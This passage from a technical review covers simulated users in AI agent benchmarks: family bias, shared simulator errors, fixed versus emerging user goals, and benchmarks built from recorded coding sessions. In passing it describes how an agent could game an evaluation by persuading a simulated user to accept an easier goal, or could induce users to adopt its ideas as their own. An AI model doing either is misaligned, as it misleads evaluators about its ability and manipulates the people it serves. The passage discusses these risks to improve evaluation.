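The scores imply that the two negative results come from only about 30 and 25 tasks. GLM-5.1's result comes from about 114, too many for chance to explain a gap of 25 points. But the gap compares scores on different tasks, and the GLM family may have written easy ones. A crossed test would check whether agents from other families also did better on GLM's tasks. Without it, the average of 0.5 points doesn't show that authorship has no effect, because hard tasks from one family could cancel a real advantage in another.

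Kamiński and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after removing each agent's own-family tasks. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.997, although GLM-5.1 dropped from second place to third. This shows that authorship did little harm to the ranking as a whole, partly because no family had written more than 18 percent of the full collection. The correction may be unfair to GLM-5.1 if its family's tasks were easy for every agent, because its rivals' scores would still include those tasks.

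### Using several families

Averaging results across simulated users from several model families reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it. If three families are each used for a third of the conversations, an agent from one of them has the own-family advantage in only that third, but an agent from any other family never has it.

Excluding simulated users from each agent's own family can rank a weaker agent above a stronger one, even though it seems fairer. In Claw-Eval, Claude solved more tasks than GPT in all three settings. But if each agent were scored only in the two settings run by other families, GPT would come first with 57.9 percent, ahead of Claude with 56.6 percent. This is because GPT's score would exclude the hardest setting, the one run by its own family, while Claude's would include it. Comparing each pair of agents under the same simulated users avoids this problem. With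 users from neither agent's family, Claude beats both GPT and Gemini, and Gemini beats GPT.

Testing with several simulated users can also show whether a conclusion depends on one of them. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared three methods of training an agent by testing the resulting agents with nine simulated users not used in training. The methods ranked in the same order with all nine, which is good evidence that the agent trained with the best method had not just learned to please the simulated user it trained with.

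A panel can't reveal an error that all its members share, and models from different developers share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

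Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much of the error in simulated opinion surveys is shared. Six models from four families answered 60 questions as residents of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys. For question *q*, answer *o*, country *c* and simulator *s*, the error splits into three parts:

error = *a*(*q*, *o*) + *p*(*q*, *c*, *o*) + *m*(*s*, *q*, *c*, *o*)

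Here *a* is the same for all simulators and countries, *p* is the same for all simulators but varies by country, and *m* is specific to each simulator. Together, *a* and *p* accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the errors. About two-thirds of that came from *a*, which cancels out when one country is compared with another. The remaining shared part, *p*, accounted for 21 percent of the original variation, and checking whether the simulators agree cannot detect it. Even among the 80 percent of country comparisons with the least disagreement among simulators, more than half of those that could be settled with the data were wrong by over ten percentage points.

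These figures are for survey answers, and Zerhoudi cautions that interactive tasks need their own evidence. The same reasoning applies to those tasks if we replace countries with agents. An error that affects every agent equally cancels when experimenters compare two of them. An own-family effect doesn't cancel, but it differs between simulated users, so testing with simulated users from several model families can expose it. The danger is a preference for one agent that all the simulated users share. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* showed that measures of realism can miss favouritism even in a single simulated user.

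EIBench has a likely example of such a shared preference. Its two simulated users agreed with each other (0.93) more closely than either agreed with people (0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). People ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash first and second, while the simulated users placed them no higher than fourth and eighth. Based on sampled conversations, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people liked Gemini's use of phrases that put it on the user's side, such as "let's figure this out together", and that both simulated users gave this less weight.

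## Goals fixed in advance and goals that form along the way

In nearly all the tests described so far, the experimenters fix the simulated user's goal before the conversation begins, and nothing the agent proposes can alter it. Using models from several families to simulate the user doesn't change that goal.

Fixing the goal in advance makes agents easier to compare. On an ordinary benchmark, every agent gets the same prompts. A simulated user responds to the agent's messages, so the prompts may differ between agents, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) sets out formally. A fixed goal at least gives all agents the same target. It also lets the experimenters write the verifier beforehand and reuse it on later agents, and it stops an agent from scoring well by talking the user into something easier. An agent that can't merge duplicate customers might persuade the manager in the customer report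 example that she only needs a chart. If her goal could change, she would be satisfied and the agent would pass.

The case against fixed goals is that people often have no definite preference until they see options or have to answer a question about them. In those cases, a test with a fixed goal measures how well an agent finds a preference that a real person would not have yet.

### Preferences that depend on the question

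The best evidence for this comes from experiments on gambling, which Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed together with related work. In a Las Vegas casino, people first chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

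Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But about 88 percent put a higher price on the second bet, including 87 percent of those who had just chosen the first. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

Economists who doubted these results repeated the experiments with stronger incentives and still found the reversals. The reversals disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. This doesn't undermine a test in which a customer returns a water bottle. But an agent that asks a traveller for a budget and one that shows two hotels might learn different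 preferences from the same person, without either making a mistake. A simulated user with a written preference would express the same preference to both agents.

The gambling experiments show that the form of a question can change the answer, but not that people form new wishes by looking at a draft. Schön (1992) describes a case of the latter in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation*. Petra, an architecture student designing a school, found her six classrooms too small in scale and redrew them as three L shapes. She saw only afterwards that each L put neighbouring grades together and that the layout made "more of a home base". She liked both results, though she had not aimed for either. Schön concludes that her intention developed as she drew.

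Petra also said that grouping the grades was what she "wanted to do educationally anyway", so she may have recognised an old wish instead of forming a new one. We can't tell which from one student's account. Schön warns against "historical revisionism", which means reading back into the start of a process what emerged only at its end. He thought this was widespread among artificial intelligence researchers.

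### A tree of intents from a finished work

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, built a simulated user that can't say what it wants until the agent helps it find out. They start from a finished story, news article or drawing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the specific requirements the work meets, such as including a tabby cat. It then makes the list more general in stages, so the tabby cat becomes a cat, then a pet, then an animal. Finally, it arranges all these intents in trees, with the general ones at the top, and writes an opening request from some of the top-level intents. On average, a work has 27 intents in between five and six trees, which cover matters such as subject, tone and structure.

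At first, the simulated user, played by Gemini 3 Flash, has discovered only the intents in the opening request. It can discover a specific intent only after the more general one above it. An intent can also be "emerging", a state between undiscovered and discovered in which the user can only hint at it ("maybe a smaller animal?").

An intent becomes known at once if the agent asks about it specifically or shows a draft that satisfies it. An open question such as "what type of pet?" has no effect, because the user doesn't know yet. Related alternatives help gradually. Each one the agent offers counts 0.25 towards the intent's threshold, a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the user would want a cat and the threshold is 0.6. A story about a dog leaves 0.35 to go. If the agent then suggests a rabbit or a hamster, the two alternatives add 0.5, and the wish for a cat moves from undiscovered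 to emerging. The threshold then resets to 0.6, and further alternatives can make the wish fully known.

In training, the agent earns a point for each intent that the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply:

reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × max(0, *n* − 250), 1)

Here *n* is the length of the reply in tokens. A 600-token reply that reveals two intents scores 2 − 0.35 = 1.65.

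Kim and colleagues had two GPT models write competing replies and used the reward to pick the better one at each turn. They then trained two small models to imitate the better replies and to prefer them to the worse ones. The table shows the percentage of intents discovered after five turns, excluding those that every model or no model discovered.

| Model and task | Untrained | Untrained, with a prompt to help the user explore | Trained |
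|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stories | 38.2 | 37.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, articles | 49.1 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, drawings | 45.6 | 40.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 35.2 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, articles | 40.7 | 41.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, drawings | 47.0 | 47.0 | 42.6 |

Training improved results in four of the six cases, by 4 to 6 points over the better untrained version. The prompt made Llama worse because it led the model to ask questions that the simulated user could not yet answer. The trained Llama model still outperformed the untrained versions when GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user.

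Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of the three versions of Qwen3-8B. They had no goal card or reference work, so they could form preferences as they went. With the trained model, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model and 72 percent for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, those shares are 21, 20 and 18 people, so only one more person gave a rating that high with the trained model than with the untrained one. The trained model's users were also satisfied earlier in the conversation.

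### A history built backwards

A person's request may also change during the work. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested whether models keep up when this happens. In its example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York may reveal a detail (being vegan), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch tasks (booking a table).

The user's final request is a task from an existing benchmark, so the outcome can be checked. GPT-5.1 invents what the user asked for earlier. For a revision, it makes up a different value for a detail, which the user later corrects. For a switch, it makes up an earlier task that shares some details with the real one. A program orders these events so that each invented value appears before its correction and the benchmark request is complete by the last turn. The benchmark's own verifier scores only the final answer. Most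 of the user's messages come from templates with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that".

The table compares the percentage of tasks the model solves when it gets the whole request at once with the percentage it solves after two reveals, two revisions and two switches.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Web research (BrowseComp+) | Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
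| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
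| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths results are the clearest, because they cover 200 problems and every model's score dropped by 16 to 22 points. The zeros for bug fixes are less informative. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They gave Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 a limit of 200, and DeepSeek V3.2's score did not drop. There were also only 50 bug-fix tasks, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop amounts to a single task.

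Switches lowered scores the most in maths. GPT-5.5 solved 96 percent of the problems after two reveals, 97 percent after two revisions and 87.5 percent after two switches. But in web research it did worse with reveals alone (46 percent) than with all three kinds of change (57 percent), so more kinds of change don't always make a task harder.

Part of the problem is losing track of the current request. On database queries with two switches, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 65 to 75 percent when each new message restated everything the user currently wanted. That was still below the 80 percent for a single complete request, which suggests that the earlier conversation hurts performance even when the latest message contains the full request.

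### An end point the agent cannot move

*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) distinguishes the target a user states at the start, *G*₀, from the target the user endorses after working with an AI system for a while, *G*ₜ, which may depend on how the interaction goes. To address the objection to fixed goals, a test must therefore allow different proposals from the agent to lead the same simulated user to different final targets.

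DiscoverLLM does not meet this condition. The set *V* of all intents in the user's trees is fixed before the conversation starts, and the set *I*ₜ of intents discovered by turn *t* is always a subset of *V*. The agent affects how much of *V* the user discovers, but not what *V* contains. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of intents, not their construction. Their method also resembles the revisionism Schön described. A writer may have added the tabby cat in the final draft, but in the tree it is represented as something the user was disposed to want all along.

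They also checked how often people in their trial reversed a preference, for instance from free verse to rhyme, and found this in only 4 of the 75 conversations. That supports their assumption that users rarely abandon an intent once they have it. It doesn't show that users' goals were fixed in advance, because a person can adopt the agent's idea and keep it without reversing a preference.

In the evolving-intent benchmark, the agent has even less influence. The user will change the location from New York to Brooklyn whatever restaurants the agent suggests, because the program scheduled the change in advance. The benchmark still tests whether an agent keeps up with changes, which is what Tack and colleagues set out to measure, but it can't test whether the agent helps people make up their minds.

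*AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, comes closer. Some of its preferences form only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a runner who doesn't know about carbon-fibre plates may want them after the agent mentions a shoe that has them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, satisfied all of the preferences less than 30 percent of the time. However, the shopping scenarios start from a randomly chosen target product, and these late preferences come from its features. If the target shoe isn't reflective, the runner can't start to want a reflective shoe, even if the agent shows them one.

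### A map instead of a violin

For example, the experimenters might start from a finished poster that advertises a summer concert in a park and shows a red violin. The tree for the picture runs from "a picture" to "a musical instrument" to "a red violin", and the simulated organiser at first knows only that the poster needs a picture.

One agent draws several instruments, including a red violin. The organiser discovers both of the lower intents, and the agent earns two points. Another agent draws a map of the park that shows the path to the bandstand as a line of music. A real organiser who had never thought of this might adopt it immediately, because half the audience got lost last year.

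Under DiscoverLLM's rules, the map gets no credit because it contains no instrument, and the simulated organiser replies that the picture doesn't feel right. If the evaluator model counts the map as a related alternative, the organiser moves 0.25 closer to wanting an instrument. If the agent keeps the map in the final poster, the poster fails the check for a red violin.

Across hundreds of trees, an agent's good ideas will match often enough only if they are common. Many concert posters show a violin or a guitar, but hardly any show a musical map, so averaging over more posters favours the agent with more predictable suggestions. Some people who used Kim and colleagues' trained model found its options "a bit standardised", but the prompted model also lacked variety, so the reward may not be the cause.

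### What designers distinguish

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on tools for writing, coding, design and similar work, and classifies what each design assumes about the user's intent. Its taxonomy covers how specific an intent is, how directly the user expresses it, how long the system retains it, who shaped it, how committed the user is to it, and what kind of gap it leaves. The kinds of gap matter most here, and the table applies them to the concert poster.

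| Gap | What the organiser wants | What the agent should do | Effect of planting a red violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexpressed | A red violin, but hasn't said so | Ask, or suggest it for confirmation | The check is right |
| Underconstrained | Any cheerful picture | Choose one | The check fails most good posters |
| Indeterminate | Nothing definite yet, but would like some pictures and reject others | Show some options | The check fails any other picture the organiser comes to like |

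Most simulated users with planted intents have a goal that they haven't fully expressed. DiscoverLLM's simulated user talks as if it hasn't yet settled on what it wants, but the scoring still uses a right answer that was fixed from the start.

Ram and colleagues found that indeterminate and underconstrained gaps make up a large part of their collection. This reflects what designers expect of users, not how often users are actually undecided. The review also covered only open-ended work, where such gaps are likely.

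How to interpret the trial with people depends partly on who shaped each intent. Ram and colleagues write that when a user picks from a system's suggestions, different suggestions would have produced a different intent. They also warn of "induced" intents, where users come to believe that the system's idea was their own. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". The participant may have already wanted what the model offered, or may have adopted the model's idea without noticing.

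Almost none of the designs that Ram and colleagues reviewed distinguish a tentative wish from a firm commitment. A simulated user could do so. For example, the concert organiser might insist on the date and place but care little about the violin. AcCoRD already gives partial credit when an agent misses a preference the user is flexible about. Scoring this way would reduce the penalty for the map, but the map would still score lower than the violin.

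Experimenters can also leave the goal open. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) gave a simulated user soft hints instead of firm requirements and encouraged it to have partial preferences, welcome suggestions and sometimes defer to the assistant. A user like this could adopt the musical map. But then nobody could write a test for the finished poster in advance, and a persuasive agent might do as well as one with good ideas. Some benchmarks built from recorded coding sessions fall between fixed and open goals, because the simulated user makes certain requests only if the agent's work gives it a reason to.

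## Simulated users built from recorded coding sessions, 2026

In 2026, several research groups began to build simulated users from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. These recordings contain requests that weren't written for a test, and they show what the agent had done just before each one. The groups couldn't simply send the recorded messages to a new agent, because each message responds to something the original agent did. For example, "don't commit yet", written to an agent that was committing its changes too early, makes no sense to an agent that hasn't tried to commit. The recording also contains no reply to any mistake that only the new agent makes.

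Many of the recordings come from a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. It holds almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to share the logs. These users interrupted or objected to the agent in about half of all turns. A language model sorted the sessions by type of user. The most common was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal but corrects the agent's work in detail. Other types included vague requesters, who leave decisions to the agent, and mind changers, who switch goals midway.

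### A developer who inspects the work

SWE-Interact uses recordings only to model how the user behaves. Its intents are still planted, because Raghavendra and colleagues took 25 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE, all of which have complete instructions, and kept the original verifiers. They modelled the simulated developer on expert nitpickers who let the agent write nearly all the code. In the current version of SWE-chat, nitpickers account for 36.7 percent of the sessions in which the agent writes nearly all the code.

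The simulated developer opens with a vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. When the agent submits code, the developer inspects the files with search and version-control commands, but can't edit them or run tests. It then raises one problem at a time and gives the exact details, such as a function's name and arguments. If the agent asks about something the task doesn't specify, the developer leaves the choice to the agent. The developer therefore reveals most details in response to the agent's work rather than its questions, and may never mention a detail the agent guessed correctly.

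For comparison, Raghavendra and colleagues ran a neutral user that had the same tasks and tools but only a generic instruction to introduce the requirements when the agent asks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.7 played the user in the third and fourth columns. The last column averages the fourth column's results with those of a second run in which GPT-5.5 played the nitpicker.

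| Agent | Complete instructions | Neutral user | Nitpicker | Nitpicker, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

The two best agents' scores fell from about 50 percent to about 25 percent, and the work cost more. Claude Opus 4.8 cost US$11.80 per task with the nitpicker, compared with $5.09 with complete instructions.

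The nitpicker's style explains little of this fall. It nearly doubled the number of exchanges for most agents and lowered the success of four of the five, but only by two to five tasks out of 75. The two best agents had already lost about 20 points with the neutral user. Having to get the task through a conversation seems to matter more than the developer's style, perhaps partly because a simulated user rephrases the instructions and leaves things out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three more tasks with the neutral user than with complete instructions, which shows how much chance can affect a single run.

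### Requirements that never came up

To find out why agents failed, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 287 failed runs, giving each run every label that applied. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for requirements that the agent had been given but forgot. Misunderstandings made up 14 percent, and requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned made up about 12 percent. The rest were for new changes that broke earlier work.

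In one such case, the developer asked for a function that takes two inputs, the address of a book cover and a list of allowed sites, and checks whether the address is on the list. The verifier also called the function with only the address, which required it to use a built-in list. Nobody had told the agent to include one, so its function crashed and the agent failed the task.

Raghavendra and colleagues accept that the benchmark itself probably causes these failures. If the 12 percent applied equally to the best agents' failures, it would affect about 9 in every 100 of their runs, compared with a total fall of some 24 points. The true share could be higher, because a run can have several labels, but some of these runs would have failed for other reasons. An agent can also cause the problem itself. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer could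 say more.

Most failures had other causes. A scoring model compared the agents' code with a list of subgoals for each task. By its count, GPT-5.5 and both Claude models eventually addressed more than 90 percent of the subgoals on average. They had identified what the developer wanted but had not built all of it correctly.

### Sending a recorded message when it fits

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the tasks themselves from recorded coding sessions, keeping 109 of 11,260. Each session had to have several real user messages, a project whose earlier state could be restored, and a result that could be checked without private accounts or live services. These requirements favour sessions with clear goals, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers ambiguous and open-ended work poorly.

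After each turn by the agent, a language model playing the user chooses one of five actions. It can say nothing (the default), ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something outside the conversation. Its instructions describe the original user's aims and follow-up messages, and when to send each message. For example, it would send "Don't commit yet" only to an agent that is committing too early.

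A recorded session has no verifier, so Wu and colleagues had a model write one list of weighted goals per task, partly from the session and the code it produced. A second model inspects each agent's finished code, runs checks and decides which goals it meets. If *w*ᵍ is the weight of goal *g* and the weights add up to 1, the score is

score = Σ *w*ᵍ · [1 if *g* is met, otherwise 0]

and an agent passes with 0.85 or more. The list stays the same for every agent.

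Wu and colleagues could extract the original session's code for 93 tasks, and that code passes only 73 of them. Some of the code was incomplete or faulty, but about 35 percent of the goals it missed concern the process, such as explaining a change to the user, and can't be judged from the finished code. The list of goals is therefore one model's interpretation of the session, and it differs from the session's final result.

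Two further measures describe the conversation:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

Intent Coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision

A correction states that the agent's work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only implies doubt. Recall is the weighted share of the original user's requests that the simulated user repeated, and precision measures how well its messages stayed within what the original user wanted. The table shows the main results, from two runs per task.

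| Agent | Runs passed | Tasks passed in both runs | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Agents that passed more runs needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 between the share of runs passed and User Correction. Much of this correlation comes from the agents with the highest and lowest pass rates. Without MiniMax 2.7 it is about −0.81, and both GLM models needed slightly fewer corrections than GPT-5.5 although they passed less often. User Correction also may not capture mistakes that were absent from the original session, because the simulated user's messages are tied to what went wrong there.

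Intent Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six agents and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues take this narrow range as evidence that all the agents faced much the same user, which seems fair. But recall was at most 0.74, so at least a quarter of the original requests, by weight, did not come up again, some probably because the agent had already done the work. Similar scores also don't guarantee that the simulated user is sound. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* later found that SWE-Together's measures detected only six of ten deliberate faults.

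Four people compared replays with the original sessions and tried to pick out the real user. They chose the simulated one 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### The reasons behind the messages

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, replaces the user's recorded messages with the intents behind them. Language models read a session, then draft, review and revise a description of what the user wanted. Each intent is an outcome or a piece of information. It has criteria for what would satisfy the user, and may also have conditions under which the user would raise or drop it.

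In one session, a developer wants a small change to a command-line tool so that the command `entire explain` prints its help text when someone gives it an argument without the flag that specifies the argument's type. The table paraphrases the four intents.

| Intent | Criteria | When the user can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Print the help text | Appears for an argument without a flag; everything else works as before | In the opening request |
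| Use a new branch | All changes are on the branch and nowhere else | At any time |
| Review the changes | The agent approves them or asks for more changes | Once the help text works |
| Add a hint explaining why the help text appears | The hint comes before the help text; the change is small | If a review suggests it |

After each turn by the agent, the simulated user goes through three steps:

1. **Assess.** A language model judges which criteria the agent's work now meets and which conditions have come true.
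2. **Update.** Fixed rules change the state of each intent. An intent is blocked until its conditions hold, then open, and raised once the user has mentioned it. The user can also drop an intent, or abandon it after four turns without progress.
3. **Respond.** A language model chooses what to bring up from the open and unsatisfied intents, and writes the message in the original user's style.

In a replay of this session, the new agent's first attempt also printed the help text when the flag was there. The simulated user pointed this out, which the original user had never needed to do. The agent then couldn't run the project's review command, so the user asked it to review the changes itself. The review didn't suggest a hint and the user never asked for one, but in another replay the user asked for a hint after the review suggested it.

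Of the 491 intents in 89 sessions, 291 had a condition for raising them, but most of these conditions only required the agent to finish something else first. Only six intents had a condition for dropping them. So the simulated user can respond to what an agent does, but it can't raise an intent that the original user never expressed.

### Scoring the user's effort

Kim and colleagues score each replay by the percentage of goals met, *s*, and adjust it for the number of messages the user had to write:

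burden-adjusted success = *s* × (*n*ᵣₑₐₗ + 1) / (*n*ₛᵢₘ + 1)

Here *n*ᵣₑₐₗ and *n*ₛᵢₘ are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five, an agent that meets all the goals after five messages from the simulated user scores 100. An agent that meets 80 percent of them after three messages scores 80 × 6/4, or 120. Whether the user would prefer the second agent depends on which goals it missed.

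The adjustment can have odd effects when requests depend on circumstances. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 71.6 percent of the goals in tasks without such requests and scored 70.6. In tasks with them, it met only 55.1 percent but scored 89.2. A request that never comes up in the replay saves a message, which raises the score. But the goals come from the recording, so the agent can also lose credit for omitting something nobody requested, such as the hint.

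### Four simulated users on the same sessions

Kim and colleagues compared their simulated user with three others on the 89 sessions, 65 of which came from SWE-Together. The first was SWE-Together's own simulated user. The second used SWE-Interact's persona, but it could not inspect the workspace and received the intents and criteria that Kim and colleagues had inferred. The third received the same intents and criteria, with a plain instruction to reply as the user. All four ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

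Kim and colleagues tested the simulated users in three ways. For replication, each simulated user wrote the next reply at points in the original session, and a judge rated how similar it was to the real one. For robustness, they repeated this after paraphrasing the session and merging some messages. For adaptation, they identified things the original agent had done that the user objected to, then told one new agent to repeat them and another to avoid them. If the simulated user responds sensibly, the agent told to avoid them should have the higher burden-adjusted success. The win rate is the share of comparisons that this agent won, with ties counting as half, so 50 means that the simulated user did not distinguish between the two agents.

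| Simulated user | Replication (0–100) | Robustness (0–100) | Adaptation (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

SWE-WhatIf's lead in the first two tests is small, and they show little about prediction because every simulated user had instructions based on the session it was imitating. The adaptation result is more important. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the disputed actions did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23, which is very unlikely to be chance. None of the other win rates was clearly above 50 percent, but Kim and colleagues tested each rate only against chance, not against the others, so the size of the lead over SWE-Together is uncertain. Nobody knows what rate the real users would have produced, since avoiding one mistake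 doesn't always lead to better work.

Kim and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for four kinds of error. The table shows the share of replays with at least one.

| Simulated user | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Lets the agent continue where the real user stepped in | Leaves out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
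| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

SWE-Together's simulated user has the best timing, but it usually has no suitable message when the agent does something new, so it tells the agent to continue. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user steps in more often, but in over half of its replays it asked for something the real user never requested, such as another round of checks.

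A language-model judge was much better than SWE-Together's four annotators at telling real users from simulated ones. Over whole sessions, its choices were 47.8 points from chance for SWE-Together and 24.7 for SWE-WhatIf. A score of 50 would mean it could always tell them apart. The two comparisons used different replays, but a simulated user can evidently seem real to people and still differ from the real user in consistent ways.

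Kim and colleagues used their simulated user to rank five agents on 58 tasks. Their ranking matched the one on Agent Arena, which uses real people's coding sessions, except that the last two agents changed places. The τ-bench studies lacked this kind of evidence, but five agents is a small sample. The ranking also changed with the simulated user's requests, with GPT-6 Sol coming first when none of them depended on circumstances and fourth when some did.

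### Sixteen people replay their own sessions

Kim and colleagues also recruited 16 people who use coding agents and built a simulated version of each from one of that person's sessions. Each participant predicted how three named agents would rank on part of that session. They then read replays of up to three turns each, without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again.

Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Random rankings would have produced about as many changes, so these results aren't strong evidence that the replays were informative. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, so by chance about 13 of 16 people would change their ranking and about 11 would change their first choice. The participants' expectations were evidently a poor guide to what they preferred in the replays, but the study can't show whether the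 replays were a better guide to what they would prefer in real work.

The most common lesson, drawn by 12 participants, was that a smaller and cheaper model was enough for their session. Participants said 49 percent of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38 percent partly did and 13 percent didn't. Some found their simulated selves too formal or too stubborn. One simulated user kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

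### A reading of what somebody wanted

Recordings make the requests more realistic, but experimenters must rely on a model's interpretation of what a person typed instead of knowing the intent by construction. In SWE-Interact, the original instructions could be used to identify a requirement that the simulated user had failed to mention, but a recorded session has no such instructions. If the models that read the session overlook something the user wanted, it may be missing from both the simulated user's intents and the list of goals, and the replays would not reveal the omission.

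Models make many errors when they interpret coding sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 sessions for places where the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. The model reported 29,896, but kept only 53.9 percent when it checked them against the evidence. Some of the rejected cases involved behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer, and in others the log contained too little information to judge whether the agent was at fault. The check helped a great deal, since two experts confirmed 93 percent of a sample of the remaining cases. But Tang and colleagues left out users' preferences and values, because they thought chat logs could not reliably show them.

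Kim and colleagues also review and revise their inferred intents, but the participants in their study rated the replies, not the intents behind them. The method assumes that users accepted whatever they didn't object to. Baumann and colleagues' data cast doubt on this. In sessions where agents contributed code, people deleted 29.8 percent of that code before saving the final version. Some will have complained first, but others probably just removed what they didn't want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge such silent dissatisfaction as a limitation, and add that a user may have stopped before getting what they wanted.

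A compromise is to set the facts in advance and take only the user's behaviour from recordings, as SWE-Interact does. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with more variety. Its 72 bug-fixing tasks have tests and a fixed pool of facts, but the way the user speaks changes from turn to turn, following patterns measured in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. The user may describe the problem vaguely or suggest a wrong cause. Only 19 percent of the recorded sessions with code changes began with a clear description and a correct idea of the cause.

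Wu, Luo and colleagues compared this changeable user with an ideal user, who was always clear and correct, on 50 of the tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards early success, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.580 with the changeable user and 0.656 with the ideal one. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.020 higher with the ideal user, and Kimi K3 scored lower. The user's manner can therefore affect a comparison of agents even when the facts are the same. But every user in this test wants a bug fixed, whereas the most common specific request in SWE-chat is for an explanation of existing code, which no unit test can check.

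## Testing whether a simulated user is good enough, late 2026

Researchers can score a simulated user on how closely it resembles people, how well it follows its instructions, or how well its ratings match human ones. A high score is evidence of quality only if a bad simulated user would have scored lower. In November 2026, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested this by deliberately damaging simulated users and checking whether their scores fell.

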